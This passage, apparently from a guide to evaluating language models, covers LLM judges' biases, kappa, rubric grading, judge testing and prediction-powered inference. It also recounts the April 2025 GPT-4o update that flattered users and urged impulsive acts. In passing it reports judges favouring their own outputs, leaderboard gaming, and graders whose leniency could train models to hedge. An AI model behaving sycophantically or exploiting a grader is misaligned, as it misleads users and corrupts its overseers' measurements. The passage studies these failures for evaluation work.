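All of those judges are now obsolete. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 newer judges, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from nine providers. They collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks: MT-Bench, with its human votes; RewardBench, with its chosen and rejected responses; and JudgeBench, in which one of the two answers is objectively better.

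To measure position bias, they showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick response A half the time:

position bias = | share of verdicts for response A − 0.5 |

Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. Small, cheap judges tended to be the most biased, but a judge's provider is a poor predictor of its bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is cheaper than Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a bias of 0.125.

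A judge with low position bias can still change its verdict when the order of the replies is swapped. MiniMax M2.7's bias was only 0.020, yet its verdict changed with the order in 18% of MT-Bench pairs, almost as often as Qwen's (19%). Its changes went in both directions and nearly canceled out, so they do little harm to a win rate over many prompts. But an evaluator who wants to know which replies were worse can't rely on such a judge's individual verdicts.

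Repeating a judgment doesn't expose position bias either. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in the audit, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because it favored the same position every time. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found that two small judges were also consistent but agreed poorly with people. Each judge scored 300 responses from a tiny GPT-2 model three times. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of responses and the other for 92%, but their scores correlated only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine people's scores. The people agreed with one another almost perfectly, so the low correlations came from errors in the judges' scores.

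Length bias looked negligible in the audit, where the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every judge. But a plain correlation is a weak test because it doesn't hold quality constant. If the longer responses in a set are slightly worse, a judge that favors length can still show a correlation of zero. Zheng and colleagues' padded lists were a better test in this respect because they changed only the length. Norman and colleagues also warn against generalizing from their single judging prompt.

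The judges' rankings depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and next to last on JudgeBench. Three generations of OpenAI models had almost the same kappa (agreement corrected for chance) on MT-Bench: 0.451 for GPT-4o, 0.451 for GPT-4.1 and 0.457 for GPT-5.4. On JudgeBench, their kappas were 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606. The newer models were much better at identifying a correct answer, but hardly better at predicting which chat response a person would prefer. An evaluator who picks a judge from a leaderboard should find out which of these skills the leaderboard measures.

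For comparability, the team turned off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning, so the same models might do better with it on.

### From 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.51

The audit's main result is that raw agreement greatly overstates how good judges are. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest kappa of any judge on MT-Bench, matched people's votes 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the 34-point gap to agreement by chance.

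Chance can explain less than half of it. If people choose each response equally often and ties are excluded, chance agreement is 50%:

κ = (0.849 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.70

That accounts for 15 of the 34 points. The paper puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one-third, which would give an even higher kappa of 0.77.

The rest probably comes from ties. The 84.9% leaves out every pair that a person called a tie. The paper doesn't explain how it handled ties when computing kappa, but it describes the MT-Bench verdicts as a choice between A, B and tie, which suggests that it kept them. A judge then has to predict ties as well as winners. With chance agreement of one-third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of

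1/3 + 0.511 × 2/3 ≈ 67%

This is very close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with ties counted, and the 84.9% is very close to their 85% with ties excluded, so the two headline numbers seem to come from different sets of votes. Results on RewardBench, which has no human ties, support this explanation. Gemini's raw agreement there was 95.6%, which implies a kappa of 0.91 for an even split, and the reported kappa was 0.898.

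A kappa of 0.51 is also better than it sounds. By the same calculation, the 63% agreement between two people on MT-Bench gives a kappa of about 0.44, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. Kappa is still worth reporting, as Norman and colleagues recommend, but the evaluator should treat ties the same way in both measures and compare the judge's agreement with that of two raters on the same pairs.

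### Win rates at equal length

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which an LLM judge compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline. Developers found that they could raise a model's win rate by making its responses longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by estimating what the win rate would have been if the model's responses and the baseline's were equally long.

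The correction works much like Arena's style control, but fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts instead of people's votes. In simplified form:

log odds that the judge prefers the model's response = a + b·d + c·g

Here a is the model's strength relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two responses, and b is how strongly that difference sways the judge. The last term accounts for the prompt, since a model may do better on some instructions than on others. After fitting the formula, the program sets d to zero, predicts the probability of a win on each prompt, and averages these probabilities.

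*RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on training with preferences, reports that the correction raised the rank correlation between the AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena leaderboards from 0.93 to 0.98. The automatic test therefore ranked models much as Chatbot Arena's human visitors did. But a leaderboard includes both very strong and very weak models, so a high correlation across all of them doesn't show that the test can separate two similar ones.

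Like style control of human votes, the method can't distinguish padding from useful detail. It also corrects only for length. Replies with no real content have won on automatic tests of this kind.

Lambert argues in his textbook that developers have used preference tuning to raise scores on AlpacaEval and similar leaderboards without a proportional gain on human evaluations such as Chatbot Arena, which are harder to game. One likely reason is that LLM judges are cheaper and faster to use, so a developer can run one on every saved version of a model and keep the version that scores best. This selects for responses that exploit the judge's weaknesses as well as for quality. Developers may also use the same kind of judge to label the training pairs, in which case a higher test score is little better evidence of improvement than a rising reward during training. Human votes can be gamed too, but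 collecting them takes more time and money.

A judge's score can also rise a long way without any comparable gain in knowledge. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 3,000 selected conversations, and its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. Training on a full dataset about 77 times as large brought it only to 6.00. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the base model scored 35.2%, the first version 37.3% and the second 47.1%. GPT-4's scores barely distinguished two models that were almost 10 points apart on the exam. (This was supervised fine-tuning, and much of the initial gain was real, since the base model often failed to answer at all.)

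### Judging a whole response or one criterion

Two recent studies of professional work show how much agreement depends on the question.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts in 44 occupations compare work products, such as reports and spreadsheets, some made by AI models and others by human professionals. The experts were not told who had made each one, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The OpenAI team also built an automated grader based on GPT-5 to make the same choices.

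In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) used 200 tasks at Google DeepMind involving material such as blueprints, medical images and maps. For each task, an expert wrote a list of criteria for the work product, 71 on average. An AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna opened each file and marked every criterion as a pass or a fail. In a study of 50 tasks, three experts independently marked the same work products.

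| | GDPval | MKA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Which work product is better? | Does it meet this criterion? |
| Agreement between experts | 70.8% | 99.8% |
| Agreement between grader and experts | 65.7% | 96.2% |

The two graders in the bottom row are different models from different years, which may explain some of the difference between their figures. That can't explain the difference in the row above, where human experts agreed almost perfectly on single criteria and far less often on whole work products.

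The GDPval figures are also less impressive than they look, because the scoring gives half points for ties, as in the Tülu evaluation, and a grader that called every pair a tie would score at least 50%. Counting only agreement above 50%, the automated grader agreed with experts about three-quarters as much as the experts agreed with each other. It did worse on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models favor their own responses. They still recommend human experts, and they excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks from automated grading.

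The MKA figures come from a favorable selection of criteria. The team kept only those with higher weights, which tended to be substantive, and says the 96.2% figure may not hold for minor formatting checks. The team also removed some redundant criteria that good work products passed easily, but this probably made the test harder, since it left a more even mix of passes and failures.

Criteria help because they take the weighing of one quality against another away from the judge. For the broken kettle, the shop's evaluator could write:

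- The reply offers a replacement.
- It asks for a photo of the damage.
- It doesn't ask for the kettle back.
- It has no more than 80 words.

Two raters who disagree about whether friendliness matters more than brevity can still agree on whether a response meets each of the four criteria. Developers can also see what to fix from a failed criterion, but not from a lost comparison. A script can check the last criterion without a judge.

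Criteria cover only what their author thought of. A reply could pass all four and still be cold or confusing, or promise a £20 voucher that the shop doesn't offer. The evaluator also has to decide how much each criterion counts, so people who disagree about friendliness and brevity will disagree about the weights instead of the verdicts. The 99.8% shows that experts applied the lists in the same way, but it would have been just as high if the lists had omitted something important. Good lists also take time to write. Each MKA task took an expert 3 to 8 hours, including solving it and writing the criteria.

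The MKA grader still passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. If one model meets 60% of its criteria and another meets 90%, a grader with these error rates would score them at about 62% and 89%, shrinking the difference from 30 points to 27. Many of the false passes came from leniency, such as passing a work product that gave a wrong value as its answer and the right one as an alternative. This leniency would benefit a model that hedges, and training against such a grader could teach it to hedge more.

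### Testing a judge on the shop's own questions

Before anyone uses a judge, Norman and colleagues propose, at minimum, reporting kappa, swapping the order of the responses, repeating each judgment at least three times, and using at least two benchmarks of different kinds. They also recommend checking for position bias when repeatability is high. This is a sensible start, but no public benchmark covers the shop's customers or its returns policy. The evaluator already has a better benchmark, the human verdicts from her blinded test.

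She first chooses a judge from a different model family than the model she is testing, one that the developers haven't used to label training data or select versions. The MKA team picked an OpenAI grader to avoid favoring Google's Gemini models. They saw no sign that it favored OpenAI's models, because GPT-6 Astra came last of the four tested. This is weak evidence, since Astra might have scored even lower with another grader. Research cited in *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that judges favor text that is predictable to them. If so, using another company's model may not remove self-preference when the two models write alike.

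Next she takes 400 pairs on which her raters picked a winner. She tests judging prompts on 100 of them, revising the wording as often as she likes. She then runs the final prompt, unchanged, on the other 300 and reports agreement only for those.

She runs the judge on the 300 pairs three times in each order. If a second rater judged some of these pairs, she compares how often the judge agrees with the raters on them to how often the raters agree with each other. Agreeing with raters 70% of the time is good if they agree with each other 72% of the time, but poor if they agree 95% of the time.

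Then she checks which model the judge's errors favor, since the agreement rate doesn't show this. Suppose her raters preferred the tuned model in 165 of the 300 pairs (55%) and the judge agrees with them on 240 (80%). If the 60 disagreements split evenly, the judge's win rate for the tuned model is also 55%. If 50 of them favor the tuned model and 10 favor the SFT model, its win rate is 68%. The agreement is the same in both cases, but in the second the judge overstates the tuned model's lead. The next section explains how she can use human labels to correct such a score. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the same general idea to position, length and family bias together.

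She repeats the comparison for the groups of pairs where she most suspects a problem, such as those where the tuned model's reply is much longer. If customers write in several languages, she needs enough pairs in each language. Zhou and colleagues gave seven judges pairs of answers to exam questions, one right and one wrong. The judges did better in European languages than in African ones, and most of them preferred answers in English over answers in another language.

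She should also test the judge on faults she has added herself. She rewrites 40 correct replies to include one false refund promise each, stated confidently. To another 40, she adds a paragraph that repeats what the reply has already said. The judge should prefer the original in all 80 pairs. Even if it catches all 40 false promises, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would miss fewer than about 7% of errors like these. If it misses ten, she shouldn't use it to judge replies about refunds, however well it agrees with her raters overall.

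Finally, she records the exact version of the judge and the prompt. Providers sometimes change a hosted model without announcing it, and a new training run may produce replies that exploit a weakness in the judge that earlier replies didn't. After either change, she needs new human verdicts on pairs that include the new replies, because a fault that appears only with those replies won't show up in the old 300.

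## Deciding when readers and numbers conflict

The shop's evaluator now has her reading notes, a win rate from raters, a fact check and several automatic scores. The decision is easy if they all favor the tuned model. Otherwise, she has to work out which of them is wrong, or whether they measure different things. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, made the wrong decision, and published an unusually detailed account of how it happened.

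### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal to the reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. These ratings probably made the model more sycophantic, because users sometimes favor agreeable responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

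The offline evaluations, which are automatic tests on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some of the experts who try out each model before release said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and according to OpenAI they never explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and some testers' unease, and it released the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

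The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with the model, which flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said that problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good.

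Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss this sycophancy. Their account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, unless the discussion took place outside formal testing. If the newspaper is right, the team had identified the problem, and OpenAI could have measured it before the launch.

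### What one correct warning proves

OpenAI's testers were right to be uneasy about this update, but one correct warning doesn't show that readers deserve more trust than metrics. To know how much weight such warnings deserve, OpenAI would also have to count the times its testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. OpenAI's account doesn't include that count, and companies rarely publish postmortems of false alarms.

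Suppose 10 of 100 updates have a serious fault. The testers object to 8 of the 10 faulty updates and to 27 of the 90 sound ones, so only 8 of their 35 warnings, or 23%, are right. If they had objected to 5% of the sound updates, about 64% of their warnings would be right. The April incident doesn't show which case is closer to reality, because the testers catch the same share of faulty updates in both.

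Even the less reliable testers' objections may be worth acting on. Blocking every update they object to would delay 27 sound updates and stop 8 faulty ones, which is worthwhile if a faulty release does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a needless delay. That seems likely for a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It is less obvious for a shop's help desk, where a faulty release might mean a few dozen wrong answers about refunds.

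Readers can also miss faults. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. Neither account mentions testers warning about that version before its release.

The shop's evaluator can keep her own record of readers' concerns. Before anyone sees the test results, each reader writes down which behavior worries her and how often she expects customers to meet it. A few months after the release, the evaluator checks whether it happened. The record will grow slowly because major updates are infrequent (OpenAI had made five to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year), but it will at least include the false alarms.

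### Sycophancy tests since 2025

OpenAI has since reported large improvements. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, as quoted in *GPT-5s are alive*, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a later update to how the model handles distress, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. The update led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standard.

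These are the company's own figures, and the addendum's safety tests use language models as graders, which have the weaknesses described in the previous section. Outsiders have built tests too. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* mentions syco-bench, which the developer Tim Duffy published soon after the incident.

GPT-5 then produced the opposite conflict. The sycophancy scores had improved, but some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October 2025 the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The scores and the complaints could both be accurate, since a sycophancy test doesn't measure warmth, and a model can become less sycophantic and less warm at the same time.

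Complaints on social media don't show how many users agree. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations, tested one such complaint with a double-blind comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The comparison took 490 paid evaluators and 750 hours of conversation, which shows how much work it can take to test a widely shared impression properly.

### What live users add

The shop could also run an A/B test, sending half its customers to the tuned model and half to the current one. The advantages over a panel of raters are that the questions come from customers who need an answer, the conversations run to their natural length, and the evaluator can see what happens afterward, such as whether a customer has to write again.

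Ratings from customers are harder to interpret, because few customers click anything. Suppose each model serves 10,000 customers and satisfies 8,000. With the current model, 2% of satisfied customers click thumbs-up and 4% of dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, which gives 160 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, or 67% positive. The tuned model is friendlier, so 4% of its satisfied customers click thumbs-up. Its rating rises to 80% positive, with 320 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, even though both models satisfy the same number of customers.

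Usage can also be misleading. In the A/B test of the GPT-4o update, users were more likely to return daily to the version that OpenAI later withdrew. At a help desk, a customer who returns the next day probably still has an unsolved problem.

Averages also hide harm to a few people. If 99.5% of customers rate the tuned model 0.1 points higher and the other 0.5% get a false promise and rate it 3 points lower, the average still rises by about 0.08 points. A/B tests are also usually short. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

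Developers learn more from written complaints than from clicks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much written complaints help a model repair an answer. They took strong answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a language model plant errors in them. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command, so the command deleted every user instead of just the inactive ones. Another model then tried to improve the faulty answer, with or without a simulated user comment. The table shows how often it fixed the planted error.

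| What the comment told the model | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No comment | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong with it | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A thumbs-down is like the second row. It helps, but much less than a sentence of explanation.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Gemini fixed the problem 89% of the time when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For Qwen, the rates were 53% and 26%. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the two revised answers against each other without seeing the complaint. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge picked that revision 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. The remaining cases include ties.

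The results on real complaints are uncertain. A language model also decided whether each problem had been fixed, and on these complaints it agreed only weakly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). People didn't check the judge's choices between revisions because they found the comparison too difficult. But the judge also did poorly on planted errors, picking the only fixed answer 54.6% of the time for Gemini's revisions.

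When the planted error was the only difference between two answers, the same judge preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. It seems to have missed errors when the answers also differed in other ways, and the researchers found signs that it favored changes of style. So when the shop's evaluator tests her judge with planted refund promises, she should put some in replies that are better written or formatted than the correct ones.

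This study is compatible with the GPT-4o incident, in which user feedback made a model worse, because the two used different kinds of feedback. The researchers used only complaints and discarded praise, while the GPT-4o reward included both. They also removed complaints that reflected one person's wishes, such as a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Users can be very good at pointing out mistakes and still be poor judges of whether a flattering answer is good for them.

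### Choosing the next check

The evaluator should make sure a conflict exists before she explains it. Both results have to come from the same model versions, settings and kind of prompt, and the gap has to be larger than chance would produce. The table lists four conflicts she is likely to meet.

| Conflict | Likely causes | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge's win rate rises, but raters see no difference | The judge favors length or style; developers used the same judge to select versions; the human test was too small | Have the judge and raters compare the same pairs, then read the pairs on which they differ |
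| Raters prefer the tuned model, but its answers are no more accurate | Its tone or clarity has improved; it states errors more confidently; it agrees with customers | For each model, measure how often raters accept answers that the fact check found wrong |
| Every number rises, but readers are uneasy | Nobody measured the fault; the fault is too rare to affect an average; readers miss the old style | Have the readers name the behavior, write prompts likely to bring it out, and compare the models blind |
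| Readers are pleased, but benchmark scores fall | The model has lost an ability; the marking script rejects its new format; the readers' prompts didn't need that ability | Read the newly failed answers, then check whether customers' questions need the ability |

The third conflict is the one OpenAI faced. If the shop's readers say that the tuned model "gives in too easily", the evaluator can write 60 messages in which a customer insists on a mistaken version of the returns policy. Suppose the current model gives in to 6 of these customers and the tuned model to 21. That is a rise of 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14, so the readers were right and the tuned model isn't ready. If the tuned model gives in to only 8, the test doesn't support their worry, but a rise of up to 15 points is still possible. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much giving in costs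 the shop.

In the second conflict, an unchanged accuracy score is no reason to reject the tuned model. If raters catch its wrong answers as often as the current model's, customers may be getting the same information in a clearer form. If raters accept many more of the tuned model's wrong answers, it may only have become more convincing.

### Combining the judge's verdicts with human labels

For the first conflict, the evaluator can combine the judge's verdicts with the raters' rather than choose between them. The judge is cheap but biased, while the raters' verdicts are what she wants but cost too much to collect in large numbers. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of judge verdicts.

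Suppose the judge prefers the tuned model in 62% of 2,000 pairs, with no ties. Both the judge and the raters also picked a winner in each of 200 other pairs, chosen at random from the same pool.

| | Raters chose the tuned model | Raters chose the SFT model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge chose the tuned model | 90 | 32 |
| Judge chose the SFT model | 18 | 60 |

On these 200 pairs, the judge gives the tuned model a win rate of 61%, the raters give it 54%, and they agree 75% of the time. When they disagree, the judge favors the tuned model 32 times and the SFT model 18 times. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so the judge is probably, but not certainly, biased toward the tuned model.

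Let J be the judge's win rate on the large set, j its win rate on the small set, and h the raters' win rate on the small set. The combined estimate is:

win rate = h + λ(J − j)

The weight λ determines how much the judge counts. At λ = 0, the evaluator ignores the judge and reports the raters' 54%. At λ = 1, she makes the full correction. The judge exceeded the raters by 7 points on the small set, so she subtracts 7 points from the judge's 62% and reports 55%.

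The full correction removes the judge's bias on average, but it adds noise. If d is the share of pairs on which judge and raters disagree, and n and m are the sizes of the large and small sets, its standard error is:

√( J(1 − J)/n + (d − (j − h)²)/m ) = √( 0.2356/2,000 + 0.2451/200 ) ≈ 3.7 points

The raters' 54% win rate has a standard error of √(0.54 × 0.46/200), or 3.5 points. The evaluator would have had a slightly more precise estimate using the raters alone. With these win rates, the full correction improves on the raters' estimate only if the judge agrees with them on more than about 77% of pairs.

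A weight between 0 and 1 does better. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show how to find the best one when every verdict picks one of two winners. Raters chose the tuned model in 90 of the 122 pairs where the judge did (74%), and in 18 of the 78 where the judge chose the SFT model (23%). A judge's verdict therefore shifts the probability of a human vote by 51 percentage points, and the best weight is:

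λ = 0.51 × n/(n + m) = 0.51 × 2,000/2,200 ≈ 0.46

| Method | Estimated win rate | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 62% | 1.1 points, ignoring its bias |
| Raters alone | 54% | 3.5 points |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 55% | 3.7 points |
| Best weight (λ = 0.46) | 54.5% | 3.1 points |

She would need about 258 human labels to get a standard error of 3.1 points from raters alone, so adding the 2,000 judge verdicts improved precision as much as about 58 more human labels would have.

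The 95% interval for the best estimate runs from about 48% to 61%, so she can't rule out that customers like the two models equally. Using the judge alone would have given her an interval from 60% to 64% and made her overconfident. If the true win rate is 54.5%, she needs about 970 human labels for an 80% chance of detecting the lead, or about 800 if she also uses the judge's 2,000 verdicts.

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on real votes from Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They treated a random tenth of the human votes as known and used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 to judge the rest. In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the judge's uncorrected 90% interval missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits. With the best weight, the interval contained the true win rate about 90% of the time, as it should.

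But these corrected intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. The 41 to 49 known votes alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points by the usual formula, so the judges seem to have added little or no precision. The judges weren't very good at predicting these votes. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in 68% of comparisons. At that rate, the shop's 200 labels would be worth about 225 instead of 258.

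The correction is valid only if the 200 labeled pairs are a random sample of the same pool. The formulas no longer hold if the evaluator sends raters the pairs that were difficult for the judge, or keeps adding labels until the result looks clear. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such methods assume the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier verdicts, though newer ones relax this. PPI also corrects the judge only toward the raters' verdicts, so if a confident false promise misled the raters, the corrected estimate will reflect their error.

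### How much a judge can save

She might hope to make up for a mediocre judge by running it on 200,000 pairs. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this won't work. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, no unbiased method that uses random samples of this kind can multiply the value of the human labels by more than:

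1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the shop's case, ρ² is about 0.25 and the limit is about 1.33. Her 200 labels can be worth at most about 265 labels, however many pairs the judge compares, and with 2,000 judged pairs they are worth 258.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation. If the judge and the raters agree only because both usually prefer the tuned model, as in the earlier example of chance agreement, the correlation is zero and the judge's verdicts don't help predict the raters' verdicts.

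Dorner and colleagues state a second limit in their paper's subtitle. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, adding its verdicts to the human labels helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels. This limit doesn't apply to the shop's win rate, since the judge agrees with raters on 75% of pairs and the tuned model wins only 54%. It would apply if she used the judge to mark answers about the returns policy. The tuned model gets 84% of those right, so if the judge's marks are correct only 80% of the time, adding them to 200 answers checked by a person would help at most as much as having a person check 400.

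A weak judge is especially misleading when it grades a stronger model against the judge's own answers, because the stronger model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues show that if each question has two possible answers, and every model gets right all the questions the judge does and more, the judge would rank the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

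In their experiments, the possible gain was usually well below double. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the gain approached double for some models but never reached it. On MMLU it exceeded double only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. These judges are old, but the first limit depends only on the correlation. A newer judge therefore helps only as far as it predicts the human verdicts better. Even an ideal judge can't predict one person's vote well when people often disagree. If an ideal judge matched a randomly chosen person 83% of the time, as in the earlier example of pure taste, the 200 labels would be worth about 330.

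The evaluator can raise the correlation in two ways. She can ask the judge how likely a person is to prefer each reply, not just which reply wins. Using a judge's probabilities consistently increased the gain in Dorner and colleagues' test on MMLU. She can also ask an easier question, such as how often the tuned model's replies state the refund period correctly. If 70% of them do, and the judge's marks match a person's 96% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, ρ² is about 0.82. Her 200 human marks could then be worth as many as 1,100. She should therefore use the judge for such questions and have her raters work mostly on which reply customers prefer.
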